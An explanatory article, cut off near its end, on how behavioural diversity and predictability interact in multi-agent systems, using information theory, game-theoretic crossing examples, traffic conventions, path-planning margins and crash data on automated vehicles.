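# Behavioural diversity and predictability in multi-agent systems

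## What do diversity and predictability mean among agents?

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers that act in the same environment, so what happens to each depends partly on what the others do. Examples include road traffic, robots in a warehouse, and drones that divide a search area between them. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and traffic often study two properties of these systems. Behavioural diversity is how much agents' decision rules differ in the same situation. Predictability is how well a given observer can forecast an agent's next actions or path.

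Both diversity and predictability have advocates. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) start from evidence that diversity makes natural systems resilient, and look for the same benefit in teams of robots. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) are concerned that a robot whose movements are hard to predict may cause unsafe situations among people and other robots. A group does not always have to give up some of one property to get more of the other, as some definitions and a little arithmetic will show.

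### Two cars at a junction

Two cars on crossing roads reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each car, together with its human or software driver, is an agent. An agent is a person, vehicle, robot or program that chooses actions in an environment it shares with others. It receives an observation, such as its own speed and the distance of the other car, and picks an action, such as braking or driving on. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A random policy gives each action a probability, such as 0.9 for braking and 0.1 for driving on, and the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities.

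A reward is a number that scores the outcome of the cars' actions. It is positive for getting across and a large negative number for a collision. Neither car can find its best action from the rewards alone, because driving on brings a positive reward if the other car brakes but is the worst choice if the other car drives on too. So each car needs to predict what the other will do.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, without being given the right answers. A program acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more of them, counting delayed rewards as well as immediate ones. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars this way on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 vehicles at a time in a square 200 metres across. Ten times a second, each moving car observes up to 63 nearby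 objects and 200 pieces of road, then chooses one of 13 steering angles and one of seven accelerations. It earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on its route and loses reward for hitting another vehicle (more at higher speed), leaving the road or crossing a red light. The same policy drives every moving car, so each one drives among copies of itself. This is called self-play. One of their two models trained for the equivalent of 630 years of driving.

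### Entropy and entropy rate

Information theory puts a number on how surprising an action is. If an observer gave the action probability p, its surprisal is log₂(1/p), in bits. An action that was certain carries 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2. Entropy, written H, is the average surprisal over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

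H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Σ means "add up over all outcomes". A car that brakes or drives on with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. For a car that brakes nine times in ten, braking carries 0.15 bits. Driving on is much more surprising, at 3.32 bits, but happens only one time in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits.

For a path made up of many choices, the entropy rate is the average entropy that each further step adds, given the path so far. Suppose a bus alternates left and right turns. Half its turns are to the left, so a turn taken in isolation is as hard to predict as a coin toss. But anyone who remembers the previous turn can predict the next one without error, so the bus has an entropy rate of zero. A taxi driver who chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin at every corner has an entropy rate of 1 bit per corner.

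Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure predictability by the entropy rate and train agents to keep it low. They point out that reinforcement learning does not do this by default. The reward does not depend on how predictable the agent is, and many training methods add a bonus for random actions to encourage exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The entropy rate here is computed over the states an agent passes through, such as its positions, so it includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. For example, a car with a deterministic policy still has a positive entropy rate on ice.

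### Predictable to whom?

The bus example shows the difficulty with treating predictability as a property of the agent. One bystander faces 1 bit of uncertainty per turn and another faces none, though both are watching the same bus. Two papers on the mathematics of observation, *Synchronizing to the Environment* and *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, state the general result that a regularity the observer misses appears as randomness in the observer's estimates.

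Cryptography supplies an extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output of a strong generator looks truly random to any observer who lacks the seed and has realistic computing time. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it. If a delivery robot used one to choose its turns, an operator with the seed could predict every turn, while the turns would look random to pedestrians.

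*Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Pittsburgh Left, a local custom in which a few cars turn left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. Drivers elsewhere expect that turn on yellow or at the start of red, so the early turn is predictable to Pittsburgh drivers but not to visitors.

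Jarne Ornia and colleagues define predictability relative to an observer who applies standard statistical methods to the agent's past states. This definition suits a robot that works beside the same people every day, but it suits a road junction less well, because most drivers there have never met and have perhaps two seconds of each other's behaviour to judge from.

### Three sources of surprise

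What a stranger at the junction faces splits into three parts. Let A be the other car's next action. Let T be its type, meaning whatever lasting trait settles which policy it follows: cautious or assertive, say. Suppose first that the observer knows how common each type is and how each behaves, but cannot tell which type this car is. The expected surprise is then H(A), the entropy of the action, and

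H(A) = H(A|T) + I(A;T)

The conditional entropy H(A|T) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the agent's type, and it measures the agent's own randomness. The mutual information I(A;T) is the additional uncertainty, in bits, that comes from not knowing the type.

Now drop the assumption that the observer has the probabilities right. Let q(a) be the true probability of each action a across all the cars one might meet, and p(a) the probability that the observer gives it. The expected surprise becomes the cross-entropy, Σ q(a) log₂(1/p(a)), and

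cross-entropy = H(q) + KL(q||p)

H(q) is the entropy of the true probabilities, the same quantity as H(A) above. KL(q||p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ q(a) log₂(q(a)/p(a)). It is zero when the forecast matches the truth and positive otherwise, so a wrong model always costs something on average. Putting the two identities together:

expected surprise = H(A|T) + I(A;T) + KL(q||p)

The terms represent the agent's own randomness, the observer's ignorance of the agent's type, and the error in the observer's model. Any one of them can account for all of the difficulty in predicting the agent.

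Suppose that when two cars meet in a narrow, unmarked lane, each must swerve to one side, and that half of all cars always pass on the left while the rest always pass on the right. Every car is deterministic, so H(A|T) is zero. A stranger who cannot tell the cars apart still faces 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it from I(A;T). A sticker on the bonnet showing which side the car takes, or one earlier meeting with the same car, would remove this uncertainty. If the cars were instead all alike and each tossed a fair coin to choose a side, the stranger would also face 1 bit, but neither a sticker nor an earlier meeting would reduce it.

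A car that always stops on amber can still surprise a following driver who expects it to stop with probability 0.1. The surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, more than three times that of a coin toss. The car's behaviour isn't random, and if every car in town does the same, there are no types to confuse, so all of the surprise is KL divergence. Unlike the other terms, KL divergence has no upper limit. It grows without bound as the observer's confidence in a wrong forecast approaches certainty, while the entropy of a choice between two actions never exceeds 1 bit.

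Mostly the parts come mixed. Let half the cars be cautious and give way with probability 0.9, let the other half be assertive and give way with probability 0.1, and let the observer expect any car to give way with probability 0.8. In bits:

| Situation | Own randomness | Unknown type | Wrong model | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-passers and right-passers, indistinguishable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
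| The same cars, with stickers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical cars that toss a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cars that always stop on amber, forecast at 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Cautious and assertive cars, forecast at 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The same distinctions arise in simulated traffic. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for improving driving policies after self-play, restores a recorded moment in the simulator and lets one car try again as different types of driver, from cautious to aggressive. The retries share the same random draws, which helps separate the effect of type from the agent's own randomness. If each retry used new draws, a better outcome could come from either.

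The wrong-model term is harder to measure because it requires knowing what people expect. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) uses a machine-learned model to generate a road user's beliefs about what others will do, then scores real driving scenes by surprisal and several related measures. The scores are only as good as the match between the model's beliefs and an actual driver's expectations. The Tartu work makes it plausible that the term matters for trained agents. Sisask and colleagues set no penalty for running a stop line, since they treat all such lines as yield lines. They then tested the policy in CARLA, a driving simulator that does count missed stop signs, and watched recordings of 117 violations. The policy did stop, but only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations there was nobody the car needed to interact with, in 24% it stopped to yield but before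 or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Much of this behaviour follows a fairly orderly rule, but a driver who assumes that cars halt at stop signs would mispredict it. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this gap between self-play policies and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting such policies on real roads.

### No agreed measure of diversity

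Behavioural diversity, unlike entropy, has many definitions. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field had no agreed formal definition, and listed four in use: variance in rewards, the range of strategic outcomes that a population of policies spans, visits to new states, and the acquisition of new skills. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) also noted the lack of an agreed definition. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) found no rigorous definition of heterogeneity, a near-synonym, and offered five.

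The definition at the head of this section is of the most common kind, which compares what agents would do given the same observation. Hu and colleagues say that two agents with the same possible observations and actions differ in policy if their action probabilities differ for at least one observation. Bettini and colleagues stress that heterogeneity is relative, so one agent on its own cannot have any. Their measure, System Neural Diversity, averages the distance between policies over all pairs in a team. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a score called expected action variation, which is highest when all agents choose different actions in any given state. In the narrow lane, a team of one left-passer and one right-passer would get the top score.

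Other measures of diversity classify the same cars differently. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one of the most basic measures in reinforcement learning is policy entropy, the randomness of an agent's choice of action. By that measure, the coin-tossers are diverse and the left-passers and right-passers are not. The same work cautions that more randomness does not guarantee meaningful diversity. Another reason to distinguish the two is that measuring diversity by policy entropy makes it the opposite of predictability by definition, regardless of how any agents behave.

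*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to tying behaviours to particular agents and proposes a measure of the range of behaviours in a team, regardless of who performs them. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask whether agents differ in structure rather than in learned behaviour. They count two agents as one structural type if, with a suitable relabelling of situations and actions, one could swap them without changing how any policy scores. Two identical cars can therefore be one structural type but two types in the sense of T above, if one has learned to pass on the left and the other on the right.

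Developers now create varied traffic from cars that share one policy, which complicates the definition of diversity. Each Tartu car receives its own randomly drawn reward weights as part of its observation, so some put avoiding collisions above everything else while others largely ignore collisions. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses the same method and describes the result as a continuum of driver preferences under a single set of parameters. Two such cars have the same policy under a literal reading of Hu and colleagues' test, because they would act alike if given the same weights. But another driver cannot see the weights and only observes that the cars behave differently. Predictability depends on this outside view, so the hidden weights belong in T.

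### When the two conflict

In this decomposition, I(A;T) measures behavioural diversity in the situation at hand. It equals the average KL divergence between each type's policy and the mixture of all the policies, weighted by how common the types are. All of this diversity adds to the surprise of an observer who has no clue to the types, but none of it surprises an observer who recognises them. Agents can therefore be both diverse and predictable, like the cars with stickers, which are perfectly predictable even though they differ as much as two cars can in that lane. The identical coin-tossers show that agents can also be unpredictable without being diverse, since their behaviour is as uncertain as a choice between two sides allows.

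Diversity reduces predictability only when the types act differently in the situation at hand and the observer can't tell them apart before having to act. Cars that differ in how they park but not in how they cross a junction cause no extra surprise at the junction. Diversity reduces predictability more when the observer is unaware of it, because the wrong-model term then adds to the surprise. For example, a driver who has only ever met drivers who pass on the left, and forecasts "left" with probability 0.99, gets 6.6 bits of surprise from the first one who passes on the right.

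A surprising action may still be harmless. If a driver in an empty car park is equally likely to choose either of two bays, the choice carries one bit of surprise, but nobody else there needs to predict it. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes counting only actions that could affect what the observing road user is trying to do.

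## Why does an unpredictable agent endanger others?

A surprise does harm when another agent has staked its own move on a forecast. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how much. Take the two cars at the unmarked junction again, and suppose that each must go or yield without seeing what the other does. If both go, they crash and each scores −10. If only one goes, it scores 1 and the car that yields scores 0. If both yield, they sit facing each other, at a cost of 1 each. In the table, A's score comes first:

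| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

### Crossing without a signal

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected score by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The crossing game has three. In two of them, one car always goes and the other always yields. Yielding would lower the first car's score from 1 to −1, and going would lower the second car's score from 0 to −10, so neither has a reason to change. Both equilibria are safe and quick, but two strangers in identical cars have no way to know which of them should go.

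The remaining equilibrium treats the cars alike. Suppose B goes with probability p. A's expected scores are

go: −10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 11p

yield: 0p − 1(1 − p) = p − 1

If one of these is larger, A should take that action every time. Mixing is optimal for A only if they are equal, which happens at p = 1/6. The same calculation for B shows that A must also go with probability 1/6. The cars then crash in 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, of encounters, and both yield in 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36. One car crosses while the other waits in only the remaining 10/36. Each car's expected payoff is −5/6, which is worse than the 0 that the yielding car gets in either of the other equilibria, where one car always goes and the other always yields.

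Most of that loss comes from waiting. With a crash penalty of C instead of 10, the same algebra gives p = 2/(C + 2). At C = 1,000, each car goes in about one of every 500 encounters. The cars crash in about one of every 250,000 encounters, and both wait in 99.6% of them. When the crash penalty is very high and everyone knows the odds, unpredictability mostly leaves both cars waiting.

### Crossing with a signal

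A traffic light could use one fair coin toss per encounter to show green to one car and red to the other. A green light then means that the other car has red. If the other car obeys its light, a car with green scores 1 by going and −1 by yielding, while a car with red scores 0 by yielding and −10 by going. Each car therefore does best to obey if the other does. When both obey, each averages 0.5, and there are no crashes or standoffs.

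This is a correlated equilibrium. A random device picks a combination of actions and suggests to each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by departing from its suggestion as long as the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews what economists have since built on it. The agents gain because they share the random event, whereas two cars tossing separate coins can still clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each scores 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other place and 0 for missing each other. Each averages 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise separately, and 3/2 if one shared coin toss decides where they both go.

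A signal can help without making anyone fully predictable. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) analyses a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Both score 6 if both give way. If only one gives way, it scores 2 and the other scores 7. If neither does, both score 0. Independent randomising gives each driver an average of 4⅔. Aumann's device instead picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both give way, only the first does, or only the second does. Each driver hears only its own instruction. A driver told to give way has one bit of uncertainty about the other, which is equally likely to give way or drive on, but it still does better by obeying, averaging 4 rather than 3.5. Overall, each driver averages 5.

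People do not always obey such devices. Forges and Ray report a laboratory test of Chicken by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow, and 53% of those that were not. A traffic signal works only if drivers can count on each other to obey it. In the crossing game, a driver with a green light should go only if the other car stops on red at least five times in six, so 75% compliance would not be enough. If a quarter of drivers ran the red, going on green would score −1.75 on average and stopping −0.75. Compliance may well be higher on a road, because laboratory subjects do not risk a wrecked car.

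### Random to others

In Aumann's account, drivers don't have to choose at random at junctions for their behaviour to be analysed with probabilities. Every player picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe what the other players don't know. Aumann builds on a result he credits to John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that if each player's scores vary slightly, in ways known only to that player, then everyone can have a single best action and still look random to others.

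So the 1/6 in the crossing game could describe a town in which one driver in six is late for work and always goes, while the rest always yield. If nobody can tell which drivers are late, the crash and standoff rates are the same as before, but the uncertainty now comes entirely from not knowing the other driver's type rather than from drivers choosing at random. Every crash is between two late drivers, and every standoff is between two who yield. If the late drivers had stickers on their cars, the drivers in such a pair would know they were alike, but still not which of them should go.

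Aumann also proved that agents' behaviour must form a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior probabilities and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected score given its information. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) In the crossing game, this means that at most one encounter in 11 can end in a crash. A driver maximising its expected score goes only when the chance of the other going is at most 1/6, so for every encounter in which both go, there must be at least five in which only A goes and five in which only B goes.

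The ceiling disappears if the drivers start from different priors. Two drivers who each put the other's chance of going at 5% will both go and crash, because the expected payoff is 0.45 for going and −0.95 for yielding. Neither has made an error in reasoning. Aumann defends the shared prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, and he concedes that very little can be ruled out without it. A shared prior is a strong assumption for a human driver and a machine that learned to drive in a simulator.

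### One erratic agent

Let A now be erratic. It goes with a fixed probability q whatever B does, and B knows q but not what A will do this time. B's best reply switches at q = 1/6:

| A goes with probability | A's entropy (bits) | B's best reply | Crashes | Standoffs | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | go | 10% | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
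| 0.2 | 0.72 | yield | 0 | 80% | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | yield | 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | yield | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If A goes more than one time in six, B should always yield. This keeps B safe, but both cars wait whenever A yields too, which happens in 80% of encounters if A goes one time in five. If A goes less than one time in six, B should go, and they crash whenever A goes too. A car that yields nine times in ten therefore causes more crashes than one that yields half the time, because it yields often enough for others to rely on it.

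In this example, the entropy of a car's behaviour is a poor measure of how much it harms B. The car that goes half the time is the hardest to predict, but it harms B less than the car that goes one time in five. A car that always goes causes no crash or standoff once B knows what it will do, but it still leaves B with the worse score every time.

All of this assumes that B's estimate of q is correct. If B believes that A goes one time in ten, but A actually goes half the time, B will go and half of their encounters will be crashes. If B knew the true rate, it would lose time waiting but avoid those crashes.

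### Left or right, and who decides

Even agents with no wish to take risks can fail to coordinate if there are several good ways to do it. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are equilibria, and neither is better. If one person keeps left and the other keeps right, they walk into each other, which happens half the time if each chooses by tossing a coin. Settling on one of several equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection. Better planning does not solve it, because the plans are equally good.

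*Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with four simulated robots on the corners of a square, each heading for the opposite corner. The best solution needs all four to pass on the same side. The paper also describes how indecision can reinforce itself when two cars meet at a junction or a narrow passage. Each car uses a model to forecast what the other will do, and at first the model may predict that one will yield and the other will advance. Then small deviations occur and both cars slow down. Each forecast now reflects the other car's hesitation and prompts more of it, and if the model treats the cars alike, it gives neither priority. Simulated cars deadlocked in this way in the paper's tests.

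The crossing game shows why hesitation is hard to end. If A slows slightly, B cannot tell whether A is giving way or just looking, and B does best to wait as long as it thinks the probability that A will go is above 1/6. B's waiting leaves A with the same doubt about B. If both stop waiting at the same time, they pull out, see each other move and brake again. Any difference between the cars, such as one having arrived first, could end this, but only if both treat it as deciding who goes first.

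The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people are often good at finding such a difference. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Any time and place would work if both people chose the same one, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Such an answer is a focal point, an option that stands out and that each person therefore expects the other to choose. But what stands out depends on the person, and a visitor who had never heard of the station would not think of it.

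The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work to explain how a solution lasts once people have found it. Lewis (1969) analysed a convention as a regularity in a population's behaviour in a recurring situation. Under his definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each person prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. Each would also prefer that everyone conform to some other, incompatible regularity if at least all but one followed that one instead. Lewis required all of this to be common knowledge. His account is arguably still the received view among philosophers, according to *Convention for One* (2026).

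Driving on the right fits well because it is arbitrary, since the left would work equally well, and self-sustaining, since anyone who drives on the left will soon meet oncoming traffic. It also lets strangers predict each other's behaviour without communicating. The rule "the car on the right goes first" would do the same for the crossing game, although the drivers' interests there differ a little. The driver who has to yield still prefers the other to go, because they would lose 1 in a standoff.

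Ordinary Chicken lacks that last preference, since a driver who gives way would be happier if the other gave way too. This is the basis of an objection to Lewis. The economist Robert Sugden argues that stable customs can nevertheless grow up in such games, such as the custom that whoever already holds a disputed thing keeps it. Lewis's definition excludes these customs because those who give way do not want everyone to conform. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf instead treat conventions as correlated equilibria, which includes both Sugden's customs and drivers who act on the colour of a traffic light. Their account seems more useful for predicting behaviour, because a driver at a junction needs to know whether the other driver will follow the rule, but not whether that driver is happy to follow it.

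Lewis's final definition of a convention allows occasional exceptions. How many exceptions a convention can tolerate depends on the stakes. In the crossing game, a driver with priority should go as long as fewer than one car in six breaks the rule. If a crash has a payoff of −1,000, the limit falls to about one in 500. Suppose one car in a hundred is erratic and ignores the rule half the time. A driver with priority who can't recognise these cars faces a one-in-200 chance that the other car will go. This is above the limit, so the driver does better to stop. But the driver then also stops for the 99 cars in a hundred that would have kept the rule, so erratic cars can delay even drivers who never meet one.

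### From forecast error to distance

Robots and automated vehicles usually plan paths rather than choosing between "go" and "yield", and they leave more empty space around another agent when they are less sure where it will move. Chiva Gil and colleagues use a common formulation in which the planner looks for the best path that keeps the probability of a collision at each step below a set limit. Forecasts of the other agent's position are often Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on the predicted position.

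Suppose a planner keeps a margin m from the predicted edge of another agent, and the forecast error in that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the typical size of a miss. The two touch if the other agent strays more than m towards the planner, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening when m = 3.09σ. To keep the risk at that level, the planner needs a margin of 0.93 metres when σ is 0.3 metres, and 3.09 metres when σ is 1 metre.

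The margin grows in proportion to the error but only slowly with the strictness of the limit. A one-in-a-million limit needs a margin of 4.75σ, about 50% more than a one-in-a-thousand limit. Better forecasts therefore save far more room than a laxer safety standard. Errors also grow with time. If a planner's estimate of another agent's speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the resulting position error has a standard deviation of 1 m after one second and 3 m after three. At the one-in-a-thousand limit, the margin then grows from about 3 m to over 9 m.

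Wide margins reduce traffic flow. Suppose that robots 1 m long follow one another through a crossing at 1 m/s, each keeping the margin from the one ahead. With a margin of 0.93 m, 31 robots get through in a minute. With 3.09 m, fewer than 15 do. The planner can keep the narrow margin instead, but the danger is large. If the error is really 1 m, a 0.93 m margin leaves about an 18% chance of contact on that side, not 0.1%. A planner that overestimates the accuracy of its forecasts runs this risk without detecting it.

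The same problem arises when robots have not agreed on which side to pass. Suppose an oncoming robot will pass either 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of a corridor's centre line, and nobody knows which. A planner that models the robot's position with a single Gaussian centres it on the middle of the corridor, where the robot will not be, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The planner then avoids a zone extending 3.09 m to either side, more than 6 m in total, so in most corridors it would have to stop. A convention of keeping right would remove the uncertainty about the side and leave only the robot's deviations from its path.

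### When the argument holds

The crossing game assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, have too little time to correct a mistake and cannot communicate. It fits cars meeting at a blind junction, cars merging at speed, and two people rounding the same corner from opposite directions. In many encounters, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Cars often reach a junction seconds apart. If B can see that A is already crossing, B yields, and A's earlier unpredictability no longer matters. Choosing in turn lets them coordinate without a signal. People who meet in a corridor choose at nearly the same time, but they can stop within a step, so they usually shuffle awkwardly rather than collide. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 m in a second, so its driver may notice the mistake too late to avoid a crash. Slow robots in a car park or warehouse are more like people on foot.

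Communication can replace prediction. Warehouse robots on one network can exchange their planned paths, and a driver can wave another through. Traffic rules and lights serve the same purpose for strangers, as a later section describes. But a signal only helps if both sides interpret it the same way. If one driver flashes the headlights to mean "I'm coming through" and the other takes it to mean "after you", both will go.

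The game also assumes that both agents want to avoid a clash. When one agent gains by surprising the other, as a penalty taker does against a goalkeeper, being hard to predict is an advantage.

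## What do crash data show?

If surprising behaviour endangers others, drivers who behave differently from those around them should crash more often. Traffic researchers first looked for this pattern in speed. Roadside instruments can measure speed, and other drivers must judge it whenever they overtake or pull out.

### Does the spread of speeds cause crashes?

David Solomon, of the US Bureau of Public Roads, compared the speeds of drivers who had crashed with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same roads in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). The crash rate per mile followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for drivers at or slightly above the average speed and rising for both slower and faster drivers. In *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 MPH Limit* (1985), the economist Charles Lave compared US states, measuring the spread of speeds as the gap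 between the average speed and the speed that only 15% of drivers exceed. States with a wider gap tended to have higher fatality rates, while average speed made no significant difference once he had allowed for the gap. Lave inferred that deaths were caused by differences in speed rather than by speed itself.

Critics have found other explanations for both results. Solomon's crash speeds were estimates taken from accident reports, and errors in such estimates can produce a U-shape on their own. Suppose that risk does not depend on speed, that true speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mph, and that the estimates of crash speeds have errors of the same size. The errors make some crashes appear to have happened at very low or very high speeds, which few drivers travel at. Drivers 12 mph from the average speed then appear 2.7 times as likely to crash as drivers at the average,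 and drivers 18 mph from it appear 9.5 times as likely.

Turning vehicles distort the slow side of the curve. A car that is hit while slowing to enter a driveway counts as a slow car, although its driver may normally keep up with traffic. When West and Dunn left out turning vehicles in a 1971 study, the excess risk at low speeds shrank considerably.

A car that travels at an unusual speed also overtakes, or is overtaken by, more cars. Suppose 600 cars an hour travel along a road at exactly 100 km/h. Over 10 km, 15 of them overtake a car doing 80 km/h, while a car doing 120 km/h overtakes 10. A car doing 100 km/h is involved in no overtaking. Even if every driver could predict the unusual car's speed perfectly, each pass would carry some risk.

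Lave's comparison has a different weakness, which Gary Davis described in 2002 as a possible ecological fallacy, an error in drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. Suppose a driver's risk doubles with every 10 mph and does not depend on other drivers. If everyone in one state drives at 60 mph, while half the drivers in another drive at 50 and half at 70, the average speeds are equal, but the second state has 25% more crashes because the fast drivers add more risk than the slow ones remove.

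Later studies of individual drivers support only the high-speed side of the U-shaped curve. Kloeden, Ponte and McLean (2001) reconstructed the speeds of cars in casualty crashes on rural roads in South Australia and compared them with other cars at the same places. They found that driving 10 km/h above the average speed more than doubled the risk of such a crash, but found no extra risk for slow drivers. A review by Aarts and van Schagen (2006) concluded that cars going much faster than the surrounding traffic crash more, and that the evidence on much slower cars was inconclusive. Roads with widely varying speeds tend to have more crashes, but faster driving or more overtaking could explain this, so it does not show that drivers are failing to predict each other.

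### Crashes as sequences of events

Automated vehicles allow a more direct look at expectations, because most human drivers have little experience of them and the vehicles' operators must report even minor crashes. In August 2026, Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison published *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* for the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, a US research consortium. They searched data on 555 crashes of automated vehicles and 39,270 crashes of human-driven ones for expectancy violations, meaning behaviour outside the range that other road users expect.

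The team turned each crash into an ordered list of events, such as "automated vehicle turns right, stops, yields, other vehicle hits it". They then measured the distance between two crashes by the edits needed to turn one list into the other. Inserting or deleting an event adds 1 to the distance, and replacing one adds 2. Turning the example above into "automated vehicle stops, other vehicle hits it" takes two deletions, so the distance is 2. A clustering algorithm used these distances to group similar crashes around a typical example. This produced 13 clusters for the automated vehicles and 16 for the human-driven ones, which the team matched up by context, such as turning, stopping or changing lanes.

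Junctions accounted for 68.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 34.9% of the human-driven vehicles' crashes. In crashes while turning, human-driven vehicles usually collided at an angle with a vehicle coming from another direction, while automated vehicles were usually hit from behind (88.9% of the right-turn group and 83.3% of the left-turn group).

Crash narratives from these two groups, which contain 76 crashes, suggested to the team that the drivers behind had not expected the vehicle ahead to hesitate. In one crash, a Waymo vehicle set off when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and a car hit its bumper at about 5 mph. In another, a Waymo vehicle was waiting for cross-traffic before turning right on red when a car bumped it at about 3 mph. A driver who looks left for a gap and assumes that the car ahead has taken it could easily cause either crash.

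Expectations also failed in the other direction. Another group contained 36 crashes, in which a human driver typically ran a red light or stop sign and hit an automated vehicle. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 322 Californian crashes and similarly identified expectations of certain behaviour and habitual rule-breaking as significant causes of the crashes at junctions.

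These studies infer expectations from short texts that the companies write themselves. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from 970 Californian reports, dated up to March 2026, and scored how fully the reports described each crash. The average score was 0.97 for broad context but only 0.48 for fine detail of the interaction. A report may state that the automated vehicle stopped and another car hit it, but give no evidence of what the other driver expected.

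Hesitation by the automated vehicle does not explain all the rear-end crashes. In one of Andriola and colleagues' groups of crashes, both vehicles had already stopped, often at a red light, when the one behind rolled forward into the automated vehicle. Remaining stopped at a red light is highly predictable behaviour. The operators' own data contain similar cases. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes eight crashes in which a Waymo vehicle travelling straight was struck from behind by another vehicle. The Waymo vehicle had stopped for a traffic control in six of them and was slowing gradually in the other two.

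The Wisconsin comparison has several limits. Its automated vehicles all belonged to Cruise or Waymo, and the data end in 2023. The human crashes come from a national sample of crash reports for 2016 to 2021, limited to urban areas in the western states, whereas California requires operators to report any collision that causes damage or injury. The report's text and table are also inconsistent about which company dominated some of the groups. Most importantly, the study has no figures for exposure, such as miles driven or junctions crossed. Andriola and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not show which kind of vehicle is safer.

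### A lower rate and a larger share

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless vehicles' crash rates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, which made the crashes more comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes. Driverless Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

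This is compatible with a large share of rear-end crashes. Let s be the share of human drivers' crashes in which someone hits them from behind. If all crashes fall to 0.32 of the human rate and this kind falls to 0.60, its new share is

0.60s / 0.32 = 1.875s

The share rises about 1.9-fold although the rate has fallen by 40%. The table applies the three reductions to a distance over which human drivers would have 1,000 crashes, assuming for illustration that each type of rear-end crash makes up 20% of them:

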